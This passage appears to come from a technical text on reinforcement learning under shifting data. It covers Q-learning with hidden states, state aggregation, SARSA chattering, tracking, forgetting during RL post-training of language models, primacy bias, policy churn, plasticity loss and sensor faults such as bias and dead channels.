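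The drift is virtual with respect to true states, because the probabilities for each state are constant, but it is real with respect to the reading, for which the correct success rate has moved from 0.50 to 0.82. If a replay buffer stores readings and holds 1,000 bells from each period, it gives a success rate of 0.66, which is wrong for both periods even though every record is accurate.

### What Q-learning converges to

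Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, worked out what happens when Q-learning treats readings as if they were states. Under a fixed behaviour policy, the estimates converge with probability 1 to the solution of

Q(o,a) = Σ P(s|o,a) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(o'|s,a) max Q(o',a') ]

where the outer sum is over states and the inner one over next readings. This is the ordinary equation for optimal values, but with apparent dynamics and apparent rewards in place of the true ones. The policy has to give every action a positive probability in every state, and the chain of states has to settle into one long-run distribution. The step sizes must meet the usual conditions and never increase.

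In a table of true states, sampling only multiplied the size of each update, so it affected the speed of learning but not the result. Here the sampling weights are part of the equation, so two agents with different values of ε can reach different results even with unlimited data. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and the agent can also respond to the bell with an action b that always earns 0.6. It learns to prefer b at ε = 1 and a at ε = 0.2. Each is the best single action for the mix of states at that ε, but an agent that knew its state would use a in R and b in L.

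Singh and colleagues used a small example to prove that the loss from confusing two states can be arbitrarily large. In one state, action A earns +1 and takes the agent to the other state, while B earns −1 and leaves it in place. In the other state the roles are reversed. An agent that can see its state earns +1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 at γ = 0.9. If the states look alike, an agent that always takes the same action earns +1 at most once and then −1 at every later step, so its total is at best −8. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected total of 0. Alternating between A and B gives at least 8, but the agent must remember its last action. Multiplying all the rewards by a larger constant increases the losses in proportion, so they have no upper limit.

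In this example, reducing exploration directly lowers the agent's reward. If the agent keeps the same preferred action and explores at rate ε, its average reward per step is −(1 − ε)², which is 0 when it acts at random (ε = 1) and −0.81 at ε = 0.1. The same cut in ε raised the score in the fully observed world of the previous section.

### How far memory helps

In partially observed problems, memory can restore Q-learning's independence from the behaviour policy. Singh and colleagues wrote that no algorithm for these problems can keep that independence, but their claim holds for agents that act only on the current reading. In the bell example, moves always work, so an agent that remembers its last move knows where it is. It can then keep separate estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, which don't depend on ε.

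Memory removes less of the shift when moves are unreliable. Suppose the door from the previous section jams half the time. After a remembered "go to R", the agent is in R with probability 0.75 at ε = 1 and 0.95 at ε = 0.2, so the apparent success rate rises from 0.70 to 0.86. One remembered command therefore halves the shift, from 0.32 to 0.16, and each further command halves it again. If the door jams nine times in ten, a shift of 0.11 remains even after ten remembered commands.

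Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, give the general rule. They call whatever the agent carries forward, such as a stack of recent frames or the contents of a recurrent network, its agent state z. Q-learning on z converges to values for apparent dynamics of the same form as above, with z in place of o. These values don't depend on the behaviour policy if z is an "information state", meaning that the current z and action predict the next z and the expected reward just as well as the whole history would. The exact probabilities of the hidden states given the history are always an information state, but an agent needs to know the dynamics to calculate them. Stacked frames and recurrent networks generally don't qualify.

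Limiting an agent's memory does less harm when the distant past stops mattering quickly. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) bounds the error of learned values for agents that remember a fixed number of steps. One part of the bound comes from the function approximation. The other comes from the limited memory, and is related to how fast an observer's estimate of the hidden state becomes independent of its initial guess. In the simple case of the jamming door, the initial guess matters for longer when the door jams more often.

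### States that share an estimate

An agent that observes the true state can have the same difficulty if its function approximator treats different states alike. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation*, analysed an agent that stores values only for clusters of states. Each state s belongs to cluster x with a fixed probability P(x|s), so one state can contribute to several clusters. Q-learning again converges, and the equation has the same form as for hidden states, with P(x|s) replacing the observation mechanism. Each state's weight within a cluster is its share of the cluster's visits under the behaviour policy. The learned values therefore depend on how the agent samples, "unlike the lookup table case".

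If L and R belong to one cluster, the agent's estimate for a moves from 0.50 to 0.82, just as it did when the sensor could not separate them. But this case is easier to fix, because the replay buffer contains the true states and its records remain correct for each of them. A designer could split the cluster and retrain on the old data. Singh and colleagues also tried an algorithm that adjusts the clusters during learning to reduce the error in the states' values. On random 20-state chains, the error fell as the clusters adapted, and the final error was lower with more clusters. These chains involved no choice of actions, so the test covered only how well the algorithm estimates values.

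Neural networks also share parameters between states, though not in fixed clusters. For the simpler case of weighted sums of fixed features, Kara lists three special cases in which Q-learning converges:

- The apparent dynamics and costs are exactly linear in the features.
- The features simply mark which cell of a grid the state and action fall into, which is a form of aggregation.
- The exploration policy covers the features well enough compared with the greedy policy.

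The last condition suggests that the agent's exploration should stay fairly close to its greedy policy. In the tabular case, broad exploration only helped the estimates.

All these convergence results are for a fixed behaviour policy. In practice the policy follows the estimates, so the estimates and the data can keep changing each other. This happens in the example with actions A and B if the agent sees both states but stores only one value for each action. Suppose it learns by SARSA with ε = 0.1, and A currently has the higher value. The agent takes A 95% of the time, and so is in the state where A earns −1 95% of the time. On average A now earns −0.9, while B earns +0.9 when the agent occasionally tries it. Later rewards add the same amount to both estimates, so B overtakes A. The agent switches to B, and the same thing happens in reverse. It can never settle, because staying with either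 action would eventually give the other the higher estimate. For general ε, the long-run gap between the actions is 2(1 − ε), so lower exploration strengthens the push towards a switch.

This oscillation between policies is called chattering. Gordon (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, explains that with a linear approximator and a constant policy, SARSA's weights would converge to a point that depends on the policy. When the greedy policy changes, the weights start moving towards a different point. Because there are finitely many greedy policies, all their points lie within a bounded region, and Gordon proves that the weights enter such a region with probability 1 and stay there. The proof assumes that the policy changes only between episodes and that the step sizes shrink in the usual way. Q-learning has no such general guarantee, and with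 linear approximation it can diverge even under a fixed sampling policy.

Gordon's region is too large to give much confidence that the estimates inside it are useful. He suggested that one could prove tighter limits if just a few policies ever become greedy after the early exploration, as often happens in practice. In *On the Chattering of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, Zhang, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022) later studied a version of SARSA that confines its weights to a ball. They established how fast the weights approach a region inside the ball. That region is much smaller than the ball as long as the rewards are not too large.

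### Tracking in a stationary problem

If the right estimate depends on where the agent has been lately, recent data may be a better guide than a long-run average. Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, argued that tracking, or following a moving solution, can then beat convergence even if the problem never changes.

Their first example, the Black and White problem, is a ring of twenty positions, ten black ones in a row and ten white ones. An agent either moves one step left or right at random, or stays put and looks at the colour. It must predict the probability y of seeing black. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008), a thesis that details the experiments under the name "Half-Moon World", gives the learning rule. The agent has a single weight w, predicts y = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and after each look adds α(c − y) to w, where c is 1 for black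 and 0 for white. The loss is −ln of the probability that the agent gave to the colour it saw.

A single permanent weight can do no better than w = 0, which predicts 0.5 everywhere and loses 0.69 per look. A tracking agent uses a large step size. With α = 4, one look at black moves w from 0 to 2 and the prediction from 0.5 to 0.88. If the next look also shows black, the loss is only 0.13. If it shows white, the loss is 2.13, but that is rare because the agent moves slowly and the colours come in long blocks. Koop ran 30 trials of 200,000 steps for each setting and measured the loss over the second half:

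| Chance of looking at each step | Best step size tested | Loss when tracking | Loss of the converged weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The advantage shrinks when the agent looks less often, because it is more likely to have crossed into the other colour since its last look. Very large step sizes did worse than the converged weight because they drive w to extreme values, and it takes many wrong predictions to bring it back. Letting w decay towards zero between looks reduced the loss further when looks were rare, but made little difference when they were frequent.

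The step size α can itself be learned. The IDBD algorithm adjusts it according to the agent's errors. At a look probability of 0.5, α ended between 4.7 and 4.9 from every starting value tried between 0.1 and 10, which is within the 4.25 to 5.5 range of the best fixed values. Sutton and colleagues report that adjusting α this way had a large long-term effect in the Black and White problem but only a small one on a comparable problem that called for convergence.

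The second example is Go on a 5 × 5 board. Both agents estimated the chance of winning from a weighted sum of small patterns of stones. The converging agent learned its weights from 250,000 games against itself and then kept them. The tracking agent started each game with no knowledge, and before every move it simulated 10,000 games from the current position to fit its weights to that position. A stone in the centre is usually valuable, for instance, so the converging agent played there even in a position where only a corner move would save its stones, while the tracking agent found the corner move. In 200 games for each set of patterns, the tracking agent won 62.5% with single points, 80.5% with patterns up to 2 × 2 and 86.5% with patterns up to 3 × 3. Its training took less than half as much computing time as the converging agent's.

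The Go result is weaker evidence for tracking itself. The tracking agent knew the rules and could simulate future play, so it was partly searching ahead, which the converging agent could not do. *Temporal difference search* (Silver, Sutton and Müller, 2012) develops the method explicitly as a form of search. The tracking agent's share of wins also rose as the patterns became more detailed, whereas one would expect tracking to help less if limited representation were the whole explanation. Koop found the rise slightly surprising and suggested that both agents were approaching perfect play, where a small advantage decides the game.

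The argument for tracking assumes that the agent can't represent the full solution. If it could see its position on the ring and keep a separate prediction for each of the twenty positions, it would converge to perfect predictions and have no reason to track. The argument also assumes what Koop calls temporal coherence, meaning that the near future resembles the recent past. If a coin toss decided whether each look showed black or white, 0.5 would be the best prediction and a large step size would only add noise. Finally, the agent needs feedback often enough to adapt before the situation changes.

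The claim that tracking beats any converged solution also depends on what counts as a solution. In the Black and White problem, the weight w works as a memory of recent colours. A fixed rule that remembers the last colour, and predicts it again with the correct constant probability, would have a loss of about 0.10, 0.22 and 0.39 in the table's three settings, which is as good as tracking in the first and better in the other two. So tracking beats every fixed weight, but not every fixed rule with memory. Abel and colleagues similarly found that whether a problem is continual depends on the chosen basis.

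A designer can add the missing memory in a small problem, but in a large one that memory may be impossible to identify or store. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) applies this argument, under the name "big world hypothesis", to agents that lack the capacity to learn the fixed optimal solution.

An agent that tracks its current situation forgets what it learned earlier. Koop reports a compromise that David Silver tested in Go, using two sets of weights. One held general knowledge from 100,000 games of self-play, and the other adapted to the current position through 1,000 simulated games per move. Against the weakest level of the program GnuGo, the general weights alone won 5% of 200 games, the adaptive weights alone won 18%, and the two together won 32%.

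## What a sampling shift does to a neural network

A sampling shift can damage what a neural network has already learned, because the network's outputs share weights. This is hard to demonstrate with an ordinary agent. An agent that explores less also collects different data, so any drop in performance could come from missing data rather than from the change over time. The clearest experiments therefore give a network the same data in different orders.

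### The same solutions in two orders

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison on language models in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and writes a group of responses. A program called a verifier gives each response a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes responses that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely.

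The prompts come at random from a fixed collection and the verifier never changes, so a correct solution stays correct, but the training data still change. If the responses to a prompt are all correct or all wrong, none of them beats the average and the prompt has no effect on the model. With groups of eight, a prompt that the model solves half the time produces a mix of correct and wrong responses in 99% of cases, compared with 34% for a prompt it solves 95% of the time and 8% for one it solves 1% of the time. As the model improves, training therefore shifts away from the prompts it has mastered, and its solutions to any given prompt change too. The model's changing weights cause this sampling shift, rather than an exploration schedule.

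Shen and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning and saved every response that scored above its group's average. They then trained two fresh copies of the original model to imitate these responses, one in their original order and the other in random order. Both copies made a single pass through the data with the same training settings, so only the order differed.

To measure forgetting, they tracked each test prompt separately. Let m(q,t) be the probability that one response to prompt q is correct at checkpoint t, and let m*(q,t) be the highest such value up to then. Two averages over all prompts describe what the model has learned and lost:

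attained gain = average of [ m*(q,t) − m(q,0) ]

unrecovered loss = average of [ m*(q,t) − m(q,t) ]

The net improvement is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. For example, suppose a model solves a puzzle 20% of the time before training, 90% at its best and 60% at the end. Its attained gain on that puzzle is 70 percentage points and its unrecovered loss is 30, so its net improvement is 40. An average score that rises throughout training can hide many such losses.

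The results below are percentages or percentage points, with the original order first and the shuffled order second. Pass@1 is the chance that a single response is correct, and pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 responses is correct.

| Task | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0 / 47.9 | 79.6 / 79.2 | 54.0 / 48.6 | 9.5 / 7.2 |
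| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B | 23.2 / 26.0 | 51.9 / 59.4 | 15.6 / 14.0 | 7.9 / 3.6 |
| Mathematics | Llama3.2-3B | 21.5 / 22.2 | 46.8 / 52.1 | 16.5 / 14.3 | 7.3 / 4.4 |
| Coding | Qwen2.5-3B | 66.1 / 64.8 | 84.7 / 85.1 | 28.4 / 25.4 | 4.7 / 2.9 |
| Coding | Llama3.2-3B | 53.2 / 57.0 | 71.2 / 77.6 | 41.8 / 37.5 | 12.4 / 4.3 |
| Coding | Qwen3-1.7B | 61.7 / 62.8 | 77.6 / 79.3 | 36.8 / 33.4 | 7.3 / 2.8 |

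In all six settings, training in the original order caused more forgetting than training in shuffled order, but it also produced a higher attained gain. The models trained in the original order had therefore not lost the ability to learn. On the logic puzzles, and on coding with Qwen2.5-3B, the extra gain outweighed the extra forgetting, and the original order finished with the higher pass@1. This shows that a sampling shift can cause forgetting without making the final result worse.

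The model may forget mastered prompts because they drop out of training. Shen and colleagues tested this by putting the solutions from all-correct groups back into the data, but the pattern hardly changed. For Llama3.2-3B on coding, the unrecovered loss was 12.5 points in the original order and 4.1 when shuffled. The disappearance of mastered prompts is therefore not the whole cause, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of changes in the mix of prompts from that of changes in the solutions.

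The measure of forgetting is biased upward. Each m(q,t) is estimated from a limited number of responses, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so even a model that never got worse would show some unrecovered loss. This bias affects both orders and can hardly explain a gap as large as 12.4 against 4.3, but it may account for part of the loss in the shuffled runs. Some of that loss may also be real. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that networks can forget even when their data come from a constant distribution, because each update can overwrite what earlier updates taught.

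### Replaying earlier successes

An agent can't shuffle its data while it is still collecting it, but it can store its successes and train on them again. Shen and colleagues tried this in actual reinforcement learning, using an extra term in the objective at each step, weighted 0.1, to make stored correct solutions more likely. The method favours prompts on which the model recently did badly, and it lowers a prompt's priority for a while after replaying it.

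Compared with standard training, replay reduced the unrecovered loss in seven of eight settings and raised pass@64 in all eight. It also raised pass@1 in every setting except Llama3.2-3B on coding, where pass@1 was 59.6% with replay and 60.5% without it. For the largest model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics, the unrecovered loss was 4.5 points with replay and 17.5 without it, and pass@1 was 41.3% rather than 34.4%. Replay also raised this model's final pass@64 from 68.8% to 75.5%, but the model had started at 77.3%, so replay did not fully protect the problems that the model solved only rarely. The attained gain was lower with replay in six of the eight settings, which suggests that keeping old solutions reduces new learning somewhat.

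The largest improvement came on addition puzzles where letters stand for digits. Standard training largely stopped improving within 150 steps because the model no longer produced correct answers to prompts it had once solved. When a prompt's group of sampled answers contained no correct one, training had nothing to reinforce, and the share of prompts that provided any learning signal fell to zero. Replay kept the old answers available, and the final pass@1 was 58.6% instead of 31.8%. An agent that never retries a good action has the same problem, but here the action is a whole solution, and training alone made it less likely.

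Two other remedies worked less well. One was a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version. It can only protect abilities the original model already had, and on mathematics it led to smaller gains and more forgetting than replay. The other calculated each prompt's average reward over a longer history, so that a group of answers could still provide a signal when all of them were wrong. On coding this raised pass@1 above standard training, but the model forgot more than with replay, probably because the history contains scores but no solutions.

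Replay also gave the model more training examples per step, so its advantage may not come entirely from better retention. Shen and colleagues developed a more cautious estimate of forgetting that uses half of the responses to choose each prompt's best checkpoint and the other half to score it. On the training prompts, this estimate showed substantial forgetting in mathematics but little in coding, with or without replay. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters, and they expect that greater capacity might reduce the interference. A change in the environment can also turn a past success into a failure, and replaying it is then no longer safe.

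### Lasting effects of early data

Igl and colleagues tested whether a network recovers once its data stop changing. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for 2,500 passes through the data. The data changed gradually during the first 1,000 passes, and the other 1,500 used the full, correct training set. Every pass had the same number of updates.

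| Data at the start, before gradual correction | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full set with correct labels (no change) | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Random labels, drawn anew at each pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels that stay the same until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small part of the set, with correct labels | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The early changes barely affected the training error, but they raised the test error, and 1,500 passes over normal data did not undo the increase. The growing dataset gave the worst result, even though it never contained a false label. It is the closest of the three to a sampling shift, since the data only expanded. A change that leaves all the old examples correct can therefore do more lasting damage than a period of wrong labels.

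Igl and colleagues proposed the "legacy feature" hypothesis to explain this. A feature here is an aspect of the input that the network has learned to respond to. When the data change, a network tends to reuse the features it already has instead of learning better ones. It replaces features that are useless for the new data, and ideal features do no harm, so the damage should come from features that are useful but not ideal.

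One experiment trained networks for 700 passes on altered data and then for 800 on the normal data. After the first phase, it measured the accuracy of a simple linear classifier that used each network's features on the normal data. Networks whose features gave about 30% accuracy at that point recovered almost completely in the second phase, while those at about 60% ended up clearly worse. This counts against the idea that the networks had simply become unable to change, because those with the least useful features had the most to relearn and still did well.

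In a further test, a fresh network trained only to copy the damaged network's answers on the training images reached the test accuracy of a normally trained network. The damaged network had answered about 99.8% of those images correctly, so the fresh network learned from almost entirely correct labels. The result shows that the problem lay in the damaged network's internal features, not in its answers.

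Igl and colleagues' remedy for reinforcement learning, Iterated Relearning (ITER), uses the same idea. It periodically trains a new network to reproduce the current agent's policy and value estimates, then replaces the agent with that network. They added ITER to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an on-policy method that limits how far each update can move the policy. ITER improved results in a maze of rooms, in a box-pushing puzzle and on average across six video games with unseen test levels. In Climber, one of these games, it raised the score on test levels but not on training levels, as one would expect if it improved the features.

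The main experiments used supervised learning with artificial changes to the data, and an agent's data may change differently or less severely. Igl and colleagues chose this design because intervening in reinforcement learning would also alter the agent's exploration or make it learn from another policy's data. They wanted to show that the effect occurs reliably, not to imitate an agent exactly, and they offer ITER as the evidence from reinforcement learning itself. That evidence is indirect, because ITER's benefit may come partly from copying the network into a fresh one. Earlier work, which they cite, found that copying a classifier into a fresh network of the same design can improve its accuracy even when the data never changed. The experiment on ordered and shuffled solutions partly addresses the limitation of the main experiments, since its data came from real reinforcement learning,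 but it did not examine the networks' features.

### Primacy bias

In the growing CIFAR-10 dataset, the network saw its first images many times before the others arrived. The same happens to an agent with a replay buffer that keeps everything. If the agent draws one stored transition at random at each step, the expected number of draws of a transition stored at step τ, by step T, is

1/τ + 1/(τ + 1) + … + 1/T ≈ ln(T/τ)

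After a million steps, a transition from step 1,000 has had about 6.9 draws on average, and one from step 500,000 only 0.7.

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "primacy bias" for a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning. Its experiments mainly used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy method that trains one network to choose continuous actions and others to estimate their value. In an extreme test, an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them and then continued with normal training. It had still not recovered after collecting nearly a million more data points.

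In a second experiment on the same task, an agent that made nine updates per step performed badly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialised agent, which improved quickly and approached the best possible performance. This showed that the first agent had collected good enough data but couldn't learn from them.

A simple remedy is to reset some or all of the network's layers at intervals while keeping the replay buffer. On a set of simulated control tasks, resets raised SAC's score (the average of the middle half of results) from 501 to 656. The same measure rose from 569 to 762 for DrQ, a related method that learns from images. Agents that reused their data heavily benefited most, and at 32 updates per step resets more than doubled SAC's score. Emptying the buffer at intervals was very harmful, so the method depends on old data that remain accurate.

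Resets do not change how often the agent samples its early data. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) reports that older transitions still dominated after resets, and that frequent resets can make the imbalance worse. It proposes letting a transition's sampling weight decay with age, although the experiment behind this argument was small. Each reset also causes a temporary drop in performance, which may be unacceptable outside a simulator. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, a 2025 study of agents that must avoid accidents, resets led to many more failures during training and did not significantly improve return.

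### Policy churn

The greedy action, which is the one a value-based agent rates best, can change very quickly, and the agent's data can change with it. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured the share of states in which the greedy action changes after a single update. Across 15 Atari video games, the share averaged about 9% for DoubleDQN, a common agent, and 6% for another agent with a very different design. At the higher rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action in each state about a million times on average. More than 50 practitioners surveyed for the paper expected much slower change, with a median estimate of 1,000 updates for the greedy action to change in 10% of states.

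Churn therefore keeps an agent's behaviour changing after ε has reached its floor. It can also replace random exploration. DoubleDQN still did well in many games when ε was zero after the first 2% of training. In another variant, the agent chose its actions with an older copy of its network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames (about 7,500 updates). This removed much of the churn from its behaviour and reduced performance in some games. With neither random actions nor churn, performance collapsed in most games.

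Churn causes a sampling shift, but Schaul and colleagues found little evidence that the agent's changing data is the main cause of churn. When they fixed the data distribution after 50 million frames and continued training, churn stayed high. It also stayed high when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the returns the agent had received. It dropped sharply only when they trained a linear function instead of a deep network. They concluded that churn comes mainly from noisy updates to a network in which each update can change the outputs for every state.

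Some churn can be harmful. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how an update changes the estimated values of states outside the training batch. These changes alter the policy, which affects the next value estimates, and the errors can build up. Reducing churn seems possible without losing its benefit for exploration. Agents kept most of that benefit when the acting network received new weights about every 1,000 updates. A method that widens the gap between the values of the best action and the others also cut churn substantially, and its agent still learned successfully with ε at zero.

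### Which mechanism does the damage

"Plasticity loss" covers many of these failures to learn. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a comparison with a fresh network:

plasticity loss = error of the old network after training on the newest data − error of a fresh network after the same training

A positive value means the network's history has made it a worse learner. The experiment with the failing agent's buffer came close to this test, since the fresh agent learned well from data that the old one could not use. The language models trained in the original order instead lost earlier abilities while still reaching new peaks. Resets are a remedy for the reduced ability to learn, and replay is a remedy for forgetting. A reset alone would erase everything the network had learned, so it works best with a full buffer.

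Researchers have linked plasticity loss to weights that grow very large, units that become nearly inactive, and internal representations that shrink to a few independent directions. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) argues that the mathematical guarantees that large networks can fit their training data no longer apply once an agent's data have changed. The guarantees rely on random initial weights, but the agent starts learning the new data from weights that its old data shaped. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticine*, a collection of remedies and tests for plasticity loss, still describe the full mechanism as unclear.

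A rival explanation is that primacy bias comes from errors in the value estimates. Early data cover few actions, so the network has to extrapolate the values of the others, and bootstrapping can then drive these estimates to extremes. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) credit this explanation to Hussing and colleagues (2024) and test both explanations with SAC on three simulated robots. They add constant-level noise to the observations or the actions, reasoning that an agent that relies too much on early samples can't average the noise out.

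Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with the observation noise, as expected under the overfitting account, but not with the action noise. In the hardest settings, unstable value estimates did more damage than a gradual loss of plasticity. A reset removes both overfitted weights and extreme value estimates, so the success of resets is consistent with both accounts. Nikishin and colleagues had already found that diverged estimates failed to return to normal after hundreds of thousands of updates, while resets let the agent start over. Neither account explains the forgetting in the two-order experiment, which involved no value estimates and only one pass through the data.

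It is just as unclear which remedy works best. Klein and colleagues conclude from their survey that general techniques from supervised learning often do better than methods designed to preserve plasticity. One such technique, layer normalisation, keeps the signals within a network at a similar scale. However, Bordne and Biedenkapp found that adding it to resets made results worse at every level of observation noise but improved them under action noise.

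Most of this work studies changes that come from learning in general. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, look at falling exploration itself. In their setting, PPO chooses a continuous action a from a normal distribution with mean μ, which the network calculates, and standard deviation σ, which often shrinks during training. The log-probability of the action changes with the mean at the rate

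(a − μ) / σ²

A typical action lies about σ from the mean, so this gradient is typically about 1/σ in size. The curvature is 1/σ². If σ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the gradient grows about tenfold and the curvature a hundredfold, so a step size that was safe may become far too big. Grieco and colleagues prove similar results for PPO's full objective, under assumptions about how its other terms behave as σ shrinks.

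They also report that σ significantly affects plasticity loss in a standard benchmark, and they argue that several known remedies work partly by influencing σ. Large gradients and high curvature are associated with plasticity loss, but the proofs do not show that they cause it. The effect of σ is separate from the sampling shift, since it would occur even if the agent kept visiting the same states. It does not carry over directly to ε-greedy Q-learning, where ε does not appear in the training objective and falling exploration affects the network only through the data.

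## Sensor degradation

When a sensor degrades, p(o|s) changes while the world responds to the agent's commands as before. The harm depends largely on whether a fault destroys information or only recodes it. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high still distinguishes the same temperatures as before, so an agent can relearn what its readings mean, or a technician can recalibrate it. If a broken wire makes it always read zero, nobody can work out the temperature from its readings, however much data they collect.

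### Which faults lose information

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz et al., 2026) gives formulas for ten faults in a single sensor channel. It builds on an older taxonomy with five categories: bias, drift, scaling, noise and hard faults such as a stuck reading. Cameras can also have other faults. In the table, x is the reading a healthy sensor would give.

| Fault | Reading the agent receives | Effect on information |
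|---|---|---|
| Random noise | x plus a new random error each time | Partly lost, though averaging recovers some of it |
| Constant bias | x + b | Recoded |
| Wrong gain | g · x, with g above zero | Recoded |
| Calibration drift | x + b(t), with b changing slowly | Recoded at each moment, but the code keeps changing |
| Saturation | x up to a limit, then the limit itself | Lost beyond the limit |
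| Dead channel | The same value at all times | Lost |
| Dirt on a lens | The image with some pixels dimmed or blocked | Recoded where the dirt dims the image, lost where it blocks it |
| Displaced camera | The image shifted to one side | Recoded where the old and new views overlap, lost beyond the edge |

A fault recodes the readings only if each faulty reading could have come from exactly one healthy reading. Whether saturation meets this condition depends on how it treats values beyond the limit. Brandt and colleagues include a hard version, which cuts every value off at the limit, and a soft version, which lets 40% of the excess through. With a limit of 2, healthy readings of 3 and 4 both become 2 in the hard version. In the soft version they become 2.4 and 2.8, so an agent can still tell them apart.

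Noise makes each reading less accurate, but independent errors partly cancel when the readings are averaged. If the error has a standard deviation of five pixels, averaging 25 readings reduces it to one pixel. A robot that stands still can average its readings directly, but a moving robot gets one reading per position, so it has to combine its readings with a model of how it moves.

### A bias that grows

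Suppose a robot drives along a corridor that ends in a wall at 100 centimetres. The command "forward" moves it 10 centimetres, except at the wall, where it stays in place. Its position sensor has a bias b that starts at zero and grows by 0.001 centimetres per step, so after 10,000 steps b is 10 centimetres. "Forward" then produces these readings, rounded to the nearest centimetre:

| True movement | Readings at the start | Readings after 10,000 steps |
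|---|---|---|
| 50 → 60 | 50 → 60 | 60 → 70 |
| 90 → 100 | 90 → 100 | 100 → 110 |
| 100 → 100 (blocked) | 100 → 100 | 110 → 110 |

At the start, "forward" at a reading of 100 always led to another reading of 100. Later it leads to 110, although the wall has not moved and the motors work perfectly. In general, the apparent dynamics are

P_apparent(o'|o,a) = P(o' − b' | o − b, a)

where P on the right is the true dynamics of the position, and b and b' are the bias before and after the step.

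The size of the bias shifts where things seem to happen, which matters only if the dynamics depend on position, as they do at the wall. In the open corridor, "forward" still adds 10 to the reading. As the bias grows, it also adds apparent movement everywhere, but here only a thousandth of a centimetre per step, far too little to notice. An agent that checked only the length of its moves would find nothing wrong, even when its map of the corridor was off by a whole move.

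As in the bell example, a replay buffer then mixes early and late records, and a network trained on it fits neither period. If the buffer holds equal numbers of early and late records for "forward" at a reading of 100, a network that minimises squared error predicts a next reading of 105.

Recalibration avoids this, but the agent first has to find the bias. Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, point out that infinitely many pairs of position and bias can explain a single reading. Differences between readings are more useful, because a constant bias cancels out. If an agent in a maze moves three steps north and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of some wall, whatever its sensor showed. The corridor has only one wall, so a bump at a reading of 110 means the bias is 10. The robot can then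 subtract 10 from its new readings and use its old records again.

### A dead channel

Suppose a delivery robot approaches a door that is open 60% of the time. It earns 10 for going through and 6 for taking a detour. If it tries the door, finds it closed and then takes the detour, it earns 4. A contact sensor reads 1 for an open door and 0 for a closed one, so the robot can always choose correctly and earn 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 on average.

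Then the sensor's wire breaks, and the sensor always reads 0. The probability that "forward" gets the robot through the door at a reading of 0 rises from 0 to 0.6, because the sensor now reads 0 whether the door is open or closed. This probability would rise again if people left the door open more often, because it is an average over the door's hidden states, as described earlier.

If the robot keeps its old policy, it takes the detour every time and earns 6. If it relearns, it always tries the door and earns 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. Relearning recovers 1.6 of the 2.4 lost to the fault, but the other 0.8 can't be recovered without the missing information. The robot must explore to recover even the 1.6, because at a reading of 0 its old estimates are 4 for trying the door and 6 for the detour.

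Another sensor or a memory can supply the information a failed sensor no longer provides. A camera might show the door, or the robot might remember that the door was open a minute ago. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) tested memory in robot air hockey, where a defending robot temporarily lost tracking of the game. Without an interruption, a policy with recurrent memory saved 99.6% of shots and a memoryless PPO policy saved 90.7%. With a 400-millisecond blackout, the rates fell to 96.9% and 33.3%.

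Those two policies differed in more than memory, so a second test isolated memory's effect by erasing the first policy's memory at the start of each blackout and changing nothing else. Saves fell from 96.0% to 50.2%. Memory helps here because a puck's recent path predicts where it will be 400 milliseconds later, but it would help much less if the tracking never came back.

### When the reward comes from the faulty sensor

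So far the reward has been correct. In the line-following robot of Bagus and Gepperth, however, the same camera image supplies the reward, the state and the signal that the robot has lost the line. Their table-based controllers use only the edge position d, and in an image 100 pixels wide the reward is highest at d = 50. If the camera slips by ten pixels, as in the earlier example, the rewards change as follows:

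| Edge position seen by a straight camera | Edge position seen by the slipped camera | Intended reward | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

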